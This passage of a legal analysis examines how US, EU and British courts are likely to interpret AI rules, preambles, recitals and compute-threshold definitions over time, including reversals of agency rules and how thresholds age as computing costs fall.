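A judge reading the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in 2050 would need the preamble to recognise the rule's subject. In a footnote, the bureau explains that under Executive Order 14434 it writes "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Without the footnote, a reader could take "advanced Super Intelligence semiconductors" to mean chips for machines that outperform people, when the rule covers ordinary AI chips.

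Who wrote the replacement rule may also matter. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Under *Kisor*, deference depends on the agency's own expertise, so a company disputing Commerce's later reading could point out that other officials drafted the text.

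### Final rules and statutes

To repeal a final rule, an agency normally has to go through notice and comment again. Congress can act faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. For a limited period after an agency submits a rule, both houses can cancel it by simple majority if the president signs the resolution, and the agency may not issue substantially the same rule again without a new statute. If an agency submits a rule in the last months of a Congress, the next Congress gets a new review period. An AI rule finished in the autumn of 2028 would therefore be more exposed to cancellation than one finished that spring.

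Republicans have tried to extend this power to older decisions, such as the waivers that let California set its own vehicle emission standards. Law360's *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves* reports that a federal judge ruled against the EPA's attempt to make those waivers subject to this power of Congress.

A statute is the hardest kind of rule to remove, but a president can still decline to enforce one. In January 2025 Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce a new law that banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and he later extended that instruction several times.

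### What a court demands of a reversal

Under President Reagan, the federal highway safety agency rescinded a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because carmakers planned to install automatic belts that drivers could detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that rescinding a rule calls for the same scrutiny as making one, and all nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. Justice Rehnquist, writing for four of them, added that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for reappraising a rule's costs and benefits.

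*FCC v. Fox* (2009) made reversals somewhat easier. The FCC had begun to treat isolated expletives on television as indecent after years of tolerating them. The Court held, five to four, that an agency must show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must explain more fully if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

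The Labor Department failed that test in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016). Since 1978 it had accepted that car dealerships did not owe service advisers overtime pay, and in 2011 it reversed itself with almost no explanation. The Supreme Court refused to give the new rule Chevron deference. Two years later the Court interpreted the statute for itself and ruled for the dealers.

*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020) concerned a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The department created the program by memorandum in 2012 and ended it by memorandum in 2017, after the Attorney General called it unlawful. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the department had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered keeping the protection while ending benefits such as work permits, or how people had relied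 on the program. The Court also disregarded the fuller reasons a new Secretary gave nine months later. An agency therefore needs to give adequate reasons when it cancels a policy, even one it can cancel without public comment.

In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), makers of flavoured vaping liquids argued that the FDA had rejected their products for lacking evidence, after suggesting earlier that they might not need it. The justices unanimously found the rejections consistent enough with the FDA's earlier guidance. A company that accuses an agency of changing position must first show that the agency had taken a definite position.

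Suppose an agency sets a threshold of 10^26 operations for AI models in 2027 and repeals it in 2031. Under these cases, it would have to acknowledge the change, consider alternatives such as raising the threshold, and take account of the developers and members of the public who had relied on it. If it had recorded in 2027 that models above the threshold could help someone build a weapon, it would also have to explain why it no longer believed that. ACUS now advises agencies to state in the preamble whether the facts have changed, the agency was wrong about them, or it draws a different conclusion from the same facts. Specific factual findings in the original preamble therefore make a rule harder to repeal, although some of them will go out of date.

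### Repealing a rule as unlawful

Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Forthcoming ACUS Paper Explores Whether Agency Experts Are "Unbothered" By Loper Bright* (2026) names three White House directives from 2025 on finding and repealing unlawful rules. Executive Order 14219, from February, told agencies to identify rules that did not rest on the best reading of a statute. A memorandum of April 9 directed them to repeal rules that conflicted with recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*, and to skip notice and comment where the APA's "good cause" exception allowed it. Courts have traditionally read that exception narrowly. A later memorandum, M-25-36, was meant to speed up White House review of repeals.

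An agency that wants to avoid a long policy justification can argue that the law left it no choice, because the statute has one best meaning and the old rule departs from it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos* gives this argument some support where Congress has delegated no discretion. *Regents* weighs against it if the agency could lawfully have kept part of the old policy.

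Repeals based on a reading of the statute are also harder for the next administration to undo. If a court rejects the agency's reading, the repeal usually fails and the old rule returns. If the court accepts it as the statute's best meaning, only Congress or a higher court can bring the old policy back. Under Chevron deference, a court that struck down an agency's reading would typically let the agency try again, but Porter Wright's *The Chevron aftershock* (2025) observes that the court's own view of the law now usually prevails.

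The bureau's repeal of its credit rule on discriminatory effects is an example. Regulation B had allowed claims of disparate impact, meaning that a lending practice harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. Such claims are often the most practical way to challenge a biased algorithm, because software has no intent to prove. In April 2026 the bureau removed them, arguing that the words "on the basis of" in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act do not refer to effects, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree. Lenders have some protection either way, because the act includes a good-faith defence similar to the one in the Truth in Lending Act.

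There is little evidence so far on how judges will treat such repeals. In April 2025, federal wildlife agencies proposed to drop a definition of "harm" to protected species that includes destroying their habitat, arguing that it was not the best reading of the statute. The Supreme Court upheld the definition in 1995 using *Chevron*, and that ruling still stands. But the Court held only that the definition was reasonable, so the agencies can argue that they were never required to keep it. Stevenson (2026), in *Trump bets Chevron's fall lets him rewrite rules for imperiled wildlife*, reported that one of the administration's biggest environmental rollbacks would be at risk if the courts disagreed with its approach.

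The administration has also asked courts to throw out rules, with mixed results. The EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to throw out the 2024 limits on soot, saying it meant to replace them. *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (King, 2026) reports that the court refused in June 2026, and also rejected the claim by industry groups and Republican-led states that the EPA had lacked the power to adopt the limits. Law360's *High Court Reopens Review Of DOE Furnace Efficiency Rules* reports that in the same month the Supreme Court cancelled a judgment upholding Biden-era standards for furnaces and water heaters, and told the D.C. Circuit to reconsider because the new administration intended to revise them. A rule still in litigation when the presidency changes may therefore lose the government's defence and, as a result, a favourable judgment.

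### How often do reversals survive?

Nobody seems to have published a count limited to repeals of rules in Trump's second term. The closest figures cover lawsuits against the administration in general. Bayles (2026), in *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals*, reviewed more than 400 cases for Law360 and found that the government had lost nearly twice as often as it won. Education Week (2025) counted 72 suits over education policy. Of the 54 that had produced some result, challengers had won at least an initial order in 36 and the government had prevailed in 18, though the government did better in higher courts.

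Both counts include temporary orders and many disputes that did not involve reversing a rule. As in the earlier counts of agency wins, the challengers chose which decisions to contest and where to sue. Judging by these figures, a hasty reversal seems vulnerable, at least at first, but we can infer little from them about a repeal that has gone through full notice and comment.

Inside Climate News' *Trump 2.0 Environmental Case Scorecard* reports that courts largely held back the environmental rollbacks of Trump's first term. The outlet thinks they are less certain to do so in his second, because his appointees now hold 28 percent of federal judgeships and favour a limited role for regulators.

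It is also unclear what a successful challenger can win. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may void a rule for everyone. If they may not, a court that finds the repeal of an AI rule unlawful might be able to restore the rule only for the people who sued.

### When the text stays but the agency disowns the preamble

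An administration that dislikes a rule may find it easier to reinterpret the text than to repeal it. In the imagined 2040 dispute over a hospital's autonomous AI system, the 2024 preamble treats such systems as covered. A new administration could publish a notice excluding them in 2031, and its successor could withdraw that notice in 2037, restoring the 2024 position. Under *Mortgage Bankers*, neither change would need public comment.

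Before 2019, a judge applying *Auer* would probably have followed whichever view HHS held at the time of the lawsuit, as long as the text allowed it. Under that approach, the hospital would have won in 2033 and lost in 2040, even though the rule's wording was the same. The original preamble's reading could still have prevailed, because the Supreme Court indicated in *Thomas Jefferson University v. Shalala* (1994) that a court should not defer if the agency's intent when it issued the regulation compelled a different reading.

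Under *Seminole Rock*, courts did not defer to an agency's reading that was "inconsistent with the regulation". Stack (2015) pointed out in *The Interpretive Dimension of Seminole Rock* that judges cannot identify such a reading until they have decided how to interpret regulations. Under Stack's purposive approach, a notice that contradicts the regulation's preamble is unlikely to receive deference.

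*Kisor* made the original preamble more important, because a judge must now consult the regulation's history before considering deference. If the preamble settles the question, the notices of 2031 and 2037 make no difference. If the text is still ambiguous, HHS can ask for deference to its current view, but it would be defending its third position in sixteen years. Hammond and Walker (2025) examined how lower courts have applied *Kisor* and think the decision offers some guidance for courts when an administration abandons a long-held practice.

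Under the rule against unfair surprise, hospitals have little cause to complain about the 2031 notice, because it relaxes a duty. But the 2037 notice restores the duty, and a hospital that bought its system in 2033 could object to a penalty for using it before the change. HHS could reduce that problem by inviting comment on the new reading, even though it doesn't have to. In *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke*, the Supreme Court accepted a changed interpretation partly because the Labor Department had sought comment on it.

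*Loper Bright* governs if the argument is about the statute, for example whether section 1557 can cover a decision that no human made. The judge would look for the best meaning of words that Congress enacted in 2010. The preamble dates from 2024, so it was never strong evidence of that meaning, and the two reversals would weaken it further. A 2028 preamble explaining a 2027 AI statute would be stronger evidence, provided the agency kept to its explanation.

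*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Beaird v. United States*, filed in the pending sentencing case, argues that Auer deference cannot survive *Loper Bright*. If the Supreme Court eventually agrees, a judge would ask what section 92.210 meant in 2024, and the preamble would be the official explanation closest to that date. In his separate opinion in *Kisor*, Justice Gorsuch accepted that an early, long-standing and consistent government reading could be "powerful evidence" of a text's original public meaning. The 2024 preamble would still be early, but HHS could no longer call its position consistent.

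| Year | HHS position on autonomous tools | Likely weight in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Covered | Considerable, because HHS published it with the rule and had not contradicted it |
| 2031 | Not covered | Low, because it conflicts with the original explanation |
| 2037 | Covered again | Low as a new agency view, though HHS can still cite the 2024 preamble |
| 2045 | Not covered again | Close to none, apart from the quality of its reasoning |

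The hospital could argue that the reversals reduce the weight of even the original preamble, because weight under Skidmore depends partly on the agency's consistency. That argument is fair if the judge treats the preamble as an expert agency's opinion. It is much weaker if the judge treats the preamble as evidence of what the text conveyed in 2024, since a 2031 notice cannot change what hospitals understood seven years earlier. The second approach seems sounder and fits better with the Supreme Court's recent emphasis on original meaning.

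So a court would probably prefer the original preamble to the disavowal, unless the rule's text clearly supported the latter. But someone would have to bring the case, and HHS would not while it held the 2031 view. It is uncertain whether patients could enforce section 92.210 themselves. For several years, the rule might have no more practical effect than the chip rule had after May 2025.

The 2031 administration could make a more lasting change by amending the definition through notice and comment. It would have to satisfy *State Farm* and *Fox*, but judges would then apply the new words with the new preamble. Issuing a notice is quicker, but the next administration can withdraw it as quickly.

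## How do European and British courts read explanatory text and ageing laws?

An EU recital is harder to withdraw than an American preamble because the legislature adopts it together with the law, so no later administration can withdraw it by issuing a notice. The EU's AI Act of 2024 opens with 180 recitals, numbered paragraphs that give reasons for its 113 articles. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the highest court on EU law, routinely consults recitals but does not let them contradict an article or create a duty. British judges make similar use of the explanatory notes that government departments publish with Acts of Parliament. Both the CJEU and British courts give more weight to a law's purpose than the US Supreme Court now does.

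### What a recital can do

The EU treaties require every legal act to state its reasons, much as the APA requires a statement of basis and purpose. Under the EU institutions' shared drafting guide, recitals should not contain "normative provisions". But negotiators who can't agree on a sentence for an article sometimes put it in a recital, so some recitals read like rules.

In *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), the CJEU held that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and can't justify a departure from the actual provisions. Sweden had prosecuted three people, including the owner of four cows, over the cows' insemination with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed whose overdeveloped muscles often make calving difficult. A 1987 directive barred member states from prohibiting the semen of pure-bred bulls that another state had tested and accepted. The Swedish court had asked whether the directive's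 preamble nevertheless allowed an exception for animals with an undesirable pedigree.

In *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989), the CJEU held that a recital may help courts interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), a dispute about export refunds for cheese, it added that judges may not use recitals to give a provision a meaning clearly contrary to its wording. Unlike the Tenth Circuit in the Colorado mining case, however, the CJEU doesn't have to find an article unclear before it looks at the recitals.

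The first case on the AI Act to reach the CJEU includes an easy test of these limits. A Bulgarian phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the company's automated billing fell under the Act, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The Sofia District Court referred 17 questions to the CJEU. One of them, printed in the Official Journal's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), is whether recitals 7 and 8, read with Article 95 and a consumer directive, require companies to involve lawyers or senior judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards" in such systems. The answer is almost certainly no, because the two recitals describe general aims and Article 95 is about voluntary codes of conduct.

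### Reading for purpose in 24 languages

In *CILFIT* (1982) the CJEU told national judges to read each provision in context and in light of EU law's objectives and its state of development when they apply the provision. *Loper Bright*, by contrast, directs American judges to the meaning fixed at enactment. Dictionaries are also of limited use to the CJEU because the AI Act has 24 equally authentic language versions. A count of how English newspapers used "deploy" in 2024 would therefore be weak evidence of the word's legal meaning.

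Since 1992, when lending meant handing over a printed copy, EU law has let member states allow public libraries to lend books without the author's permission. In *Vereniging Openbare Bibliotheken* (2016), the CJEU held that "lending" could include e-books if the library lent each copy to one reader at a time. It relied partly on a recital stating that copyright must adapt to new forms of exploitation. A year earlier, though, it had refused to let France and Luxembourg apply a reduced rate of value added tax to e-books. The tax directive referred to books on a "physical means of support", and that wording was too specific for the directive's purpose to override.

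Generative AI has now raised the same kind of question. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. A 2019 directive permits copying for text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns. The question is whether that definition, written three years before ChatGPT, covers training a language model.

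Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the CJEU, reads the exception by its text, context and purpose in his opinion of November 3, 2026 in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026). He concludes that it generally covers training, according to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He also thinks the Court should decline to rule on that point, since nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles.

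He reasons that the publishers' right is meant to protect investment in a publication, not to give anyone a monopoly on news. An answer from the chatbot that only reports facts is therefore lawful, but one that recognisably reuses an article's expression, so that the reader no longer needs the original, may infringe. The directive does not contain this test. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

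### Guidelines and the code of practice

The Commission, the EU's executive, also explains the law in documents that the legislature never adopted. The CJEU settled their basic status in *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), a case about Commission recommendations on occupational diseases. Recommendations create no rights that a person can enforce in court, but national judges must consider them, especially when they clarify national measures that implement them or when they supplement binding EU provisions. Skidmore weight is similar, except that it depends on whether the American agency's interpretation persuades the judge.

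In 2025 the Commission published guidelines on three parts of the AI Act: the definition of an AI system, the prohibited practices and the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. Some passages go well beyond the articles. For example, the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a recital suggests that models with at least a billion parameters qualify. The guidelines instead use 10^23 operations of training compute, combined with the ability to generate text or speech, or to make images or video from text. This compute figure is a hundredth of the Act's separate threshold for models with systemic risk.

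A court in 2050 would have to consider the figure of 10^23 but could go back to "significant generality" if narrow, harmless programs routinely exceeded it. The guidelines on the definition of an AI system are more vulnerable to challenge. The article's definition depends on whether a system "infers" how to produce its outputs. The guidelines appear to exclude some uses of established statistical methods, such as logistic regression, while accepting that these methods can infer. Banks have long used logistic regression to score borrowers. A rejected borrower could argue that the exclusion contradicts the article, and the Court would be free to agree.

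Guidelines restrict the Commission more than anyone else. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about cartel fines, the CJEU held that the Commission cannot depart from its own published guidelines in a particular case without giving reasons consistent with equal treatment. That helps developers of general-purpose models, because the Commission itself enforces the rules on those models. It has had that power since August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), and in October Euronews described a first enforcement test over incidents at AI labs (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, and *Expedia* (2012) suggests that a Commission notice does not bind them.

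The code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, has a firmer legal basis. The Act lets a developer rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised technical standard replaces it, and requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. This protection is still weaker than what American lenders get from the Truth in Lending commentary, because the CJEU could hold that an article requires more than the code does, and its interpretations normally apply from the date the provision took effect.

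### A crash simulator in a Sofia courtroom

A second Bulgarian case could show how the Court treats a recital that goes further than the text. In a dispute between two insurers, the court's expert used software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The software's maker did not intend it for the EU market, so the expert adapted it to European standards and checked the results. The Sofia court asks whether such software is a "high-risk AI system", a category that carries strict duties on testing, documentation and human oversight.

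The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended for use by a judicial authority "or on their behalf" to help it research and interpret facts and law. As EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* points out, an expert is not a judicial authority, and a literal reading probably leaves out the expert's software. But Recital 61 explains the category by the risk of "biases, errors and opacity", which is the same whether the judge or the expert runs the program.

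The commentary suggests that the Court could borrow its reasoning from *SCHUFA* (2023). In that case, a German credit agency scored a borrower and left the lending decision to the bank. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the agency argued that it had made no decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because a narrower reading would have left a gap in the borrower's protection. By the same logic, the crash software would matter if the judge relied heavily on its output.

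The Court would probably accept part of that argument. A court-appointed expert can fairly be described as acting on the court's behalf, and working out how two cars collided is research into facts. The recital would then support a meaning that the words allow, as *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* requires. But under the Act, the category also depends on the purpose the software's provider intended, and a recital cannot remove that condition. A general simulator sold to engineers would therefore stay outside the category unless someone repurposed it for court work. Under Article 25, a person who does that can take on the provider's duties, which an expert who only adjusted some settings might not expect.

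Recital 61 adds that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain human. No article contains this requirement. The Court could not derive a ban on automated judgments from the recital alone, but it could cite the recital when applying the right to a fair trial in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The Court may never get that far. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, May 2026) argues that both Bulgarian cases rest on the Act's right to an explanation, Article 86, and that neither can succeed on it yet because the disputes began before the relevant provisions applied. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the CJEU refused on May 21, 2026 to apply part of the new media freedom regulation to earlier disputes. The Court does not appear to have decided either AI Act case by early December 2026.

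An amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026 and gave businesses more time to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. From December 2, 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices came too early to cover these bans. The amending regulation has its own recitals, and the EU's online consolidated texts generally leave recitals out, so a judge in 2050 will have to match each amended article with the recitals of the right regulation.

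### Britain: the Act that is "always speaking"

British courts treat an old statute as "always speaking", meaning that it can apply to new circumstances. The usual starting point is *Royal College of Nursing v Department of Health and Social Security* (1981). The Abortion Act 1967 protected abortions only if "a registered medical practitioner" terminated the pregnancy. Abortions were usually surgical in 1967, but by the late 1970s doctors were also inducing them with drugs, and nurses administered much of the treatment over many hours. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held by three votes to two that this practice was lawful as long as a doctor remained in charge.

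Lord Wilberforce dissented, but later judges adopted his account of how to apply an Act to new facts. Courts may do so if the facts are of the same kind as those Parliament addressed, or if the Act's clear purpose can't otherwise be met. They should be slower to do so if the Act is restrictive. They may not ask what Parliament would have done if it had thought of the new situation.

The House of Lords went further in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003). A 1990 Act regulated embryo research and defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Scientists later learned to create embryos by cloning, without fertilisation. A campaigner against embryo research argued that the Act did not cover them. The Lords unanimously disagreed, because Parliament had meant to regulate all live human embryos created outside the body and had mentioned fertilisation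 only because it knew of no other way to make one. Lord Bingham explained that an Act about dogs could never cover cats, but could cover animals that people came to regard as dogs only after it was passed.

The US Supreme Court, which kept to the literal definition in the bump stock case, would probably have decided *Quintavalle* differently. Critics can fairly object that the judges gave almost no effect to the words "where fertilisation is complete" in the definition. In the decision's defence, the opposite result would have left cloned embryos unregulated, even though the Act was designed to regulate all embryos.

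The principle has limits. In *News Corp UK & Ireland v HMRC* (2023), the publisher of *The Times* claimed that its digital editions from 2010 to 2016 were "newspapers", which have a zero rate of VAT. The Supreme Court confirmed that judges should normally take later technological change into account, but it unanimously ruled against the publisher. EU law, which then bound Britain, allowed the country to keep its old zero rates but not to extend them, and the zero rate for newspapers had covered only physical goods. Parliament's purpose of promoting reading could not override that restriction.

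British judges also consult explanatory notes, which departments have published with most government Acts since 1999. Parliament does not vote on the notes. In a 2002 case about support for asylum seekers, Lord Steyn accepted them as evidence of an Act's background and the problem it addressed, even where the wording is not ambiguous. But he refused to treat the government's wishes about an Act's scope as Parliament's will. In *R (O) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2022), the Supreme Court called such aids secondary and held that they cannot displace clear words. Ministers' regulations carry a similar note, which states that it is not part of the regulations.

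### A company bound by both systems

| | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory text | Often only after the judge finds the rule unclear, despite *Kisor* | Read with the article from the start | Read with the Act for its background |
| Purpose | Rarely overcomes the wording | Often decides between possible readings | Can extend a definition, as in *Quintavalle* |
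| Passage of time | Meaning fixed at enactment, though new things may fit it | Depends partly on how EU law has evolved by the time of application | "Always speaking", unless the text is tied to its time |

In the imagined hospital case, an American judge might decide from the word "support" alone that the rule does not cover an autonomous system. A judge in Luxembourg would read the word alongside a recital covering autonomous tools and ask why patients should lose protection when no doctor is involved. A British judge would probably also find that the rule covers the system, based on the Act's purpose and the explanatory notes.

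An AI developer that sells in both the United States and the EU should therefore be careful about relying on its American legal advice in the EU. An argument that a product falls just outside a definition may succeed in Texas but fail in Luxembourg, especially if a recital mentions the risk the product creates. The developer should also expect its EU duties to widen without any amendment, as the meaning of "lending" did for libraries, whereas its American duties are more likely to change through a rewrite by Congress or an agency.

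Reading a law for its purpose can favour companies too. If the CJEU follows Szpunar, a 2019 exception will permit AI training in Europe that American developers must defend in court under the older doctrine of fair use. So a company cannot assume the European reading is always stricter and apply it everywhere. It has to work out separately what the same word requires in each place. For American courts it needs evidence of how people used the word when the law passed, and for European courts it needs the recitals, the other language versions and the current guidelines.

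## How do today's AI laws define what they cover, and how will those words age?

A developer that wants to know whether an AI safety law applies to its model in 2026 usually has to count the arithmetic operations used to train it. California, New York and the EU all identify the most advanced models partly by a threshold for this training compute. Such a threshold is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but the amount of compute needed to reach a given capability changes every year. In California and New York, only the legislature can change the threshold.

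### Definitions in force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law defines a "frontier model" as one designed for general output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained on a broad data set with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) count towards that total. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

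SB 53's rule for adding up compute will probably cause disputes. Suppose a hospital software company downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. The model exceeds the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. But the law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model, so the software company probably has no duties under it. The state could reply that the fine-tuning clause adds the original training run to later changes regardless of who did each.

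SB 53 also has a trigger based on harm. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments narrowed some kinds of "critical safety incident" to events that actually cause harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. This wording should age well, because judges in 2050 will still understand what "injury" means. But the state may not hear of a theft until someone has used the stolen model to hurt people.

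New York's law reached nearly the same wording as California's after an amendment. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act of December 2025 covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. On March 27, 2026 Governor Hochul signed an amended version, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as closely tracking California's law. It uses California's definition of the covered models, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that revenue replaced compute as the test for a large developer. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according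 to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's AI Act defines an "AI system" by its ability to infer outputs from inputs. The Commission's 2021 proposal instead listed techniques, such as machine learning and statistical methods, in an annex that the Commission could update. Under the Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold as carrying systemic risk.

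| Law and term | Trigger | Who can change it | Procedure | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, "frontier model" | Compute: over 10^26 operations | Legislature | New statute, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | California |
| California, "large frontier developer" | Revenue: over $500 million | Legislature | As above | California |
| California, "critical safety incident" | Mostly harm | Legislature | New statute | California |
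| New York, "frontier model" | Compute: over 10^26 operations | Legislature | New statute | New York |
| New York, "large frontier developer" | Revenue | Legislature | New statute | New York |
| EU, "AI system" | Function: inference | Parliament and Council | Amending law, on a Commission proposal | CJEU |
| EU, model with "systemic risk" | Capability, presumed above 10^25 operations | Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or Council can block | CJEU |

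*Loper Bright* does not apply to the state laws, because it interpreted the federal APA. California's courts decide for themselves what a statute means and give an agency's view as much weight as the circumstances justify, much as under *Skidmore*. New York's courts give an agency's view more weight on technical matters than on questions of wording alone.

California based its description of an AI model on the same international definition the EU used, so both laws use the verb "infer". Lawyers in California could therefore cite an EU court's ruling on which software infers. The ruling would not be binding there, but it might be the only judicial discussion of the word.

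### Three federal bills

Congress has three serious AI proposals before it, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison in the newsletter Transformer, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Stage on December 4, 2026 | What it would control | Who would check |
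|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Revised version of a July bill | Frontier developers, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Announced in the Senate on December 3 | Release of advanced models, which would need approval | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Discussion draft of December 2 | Use of frontier models inside or outside the company | Government evaluators placed in the companies |

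The definitions may well change before any vote. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set requirements in tiers by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and its sponsors wanted uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. All three current proposals would leave stronger state laws in force. If one passes, a developer might be subject to a federal definition of a frontier model as well as California's and New York's, and these definitions could age at different rates as different courts interpret them.

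The bills already use "deploy" in different senses. SB 53 defines it as making a model available to a third party, which excludes a company's own use, though the act addresses the risks of internal use separately. The SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would require tests before "internal or external deployment", so there the word must cover both. A judge in 2050 who looks to statutes from the 2020s for the ordinary meaning of "deploy" will find that legislators had not settled on one.

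### How a compute threshold ages

Congress has tried a computing threshold before. A 1997 defence statute required exporters to notify the government before sending certain countries any computer faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. The president could raise the threshold, but the change could take effect only 180 days after a report to Congress. By 1999 Apple was advertising its Power Mac G4 desktop as so fast that the government restricted its export. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days, and by early 2002 the threshold was 190,000 million. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced the unit of measurement.

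A threshold for training compute can also miss models that matter. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was far better at mathematics but took about 4 × 10^24 by Epoch's estimate, roughly a fifth as much. That put R1 below the European threshold as well as the American ones. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that pace held for five years, a developer could match a 2026 model trained with 10^26 operations using about 6 × 10^23, and no law in the table would presume the new model dangerous.

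Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is a particularly direct way to stay under a computing threshold. New York's legislature recognized this, and the version of its AI bill passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. California's definition has no equivalent clause.

A company can also get better results from a model after training by letting it work longer on each problem. In November 2025 ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract reasoning called ARC-AGI-2, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent at about 81 cents a task. The model's Deep Think mode, which uses much more computing on each answer, scored 45 percent at about $77 a task. None of that extra computing is training, so it would not count towards 10^26. Computing done at the time of use is hard to include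 in a definition because the customer often decides how much to use.

Meanwhile, ordinary systems are growing past the threshold of 10^25 operations. GPT-4 was probably the first model above it, in March 2023, and by June 2025 Epoch had counted more than 30. In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would be above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. They also tested a threshold that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their forecast, it covered a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

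Most of the growth comes from falling computing prices. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in real training. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. If computing became 30 percent more cost-effective each year, the same job would cost about $260,000 in 2050, which a regional bus company could afford.

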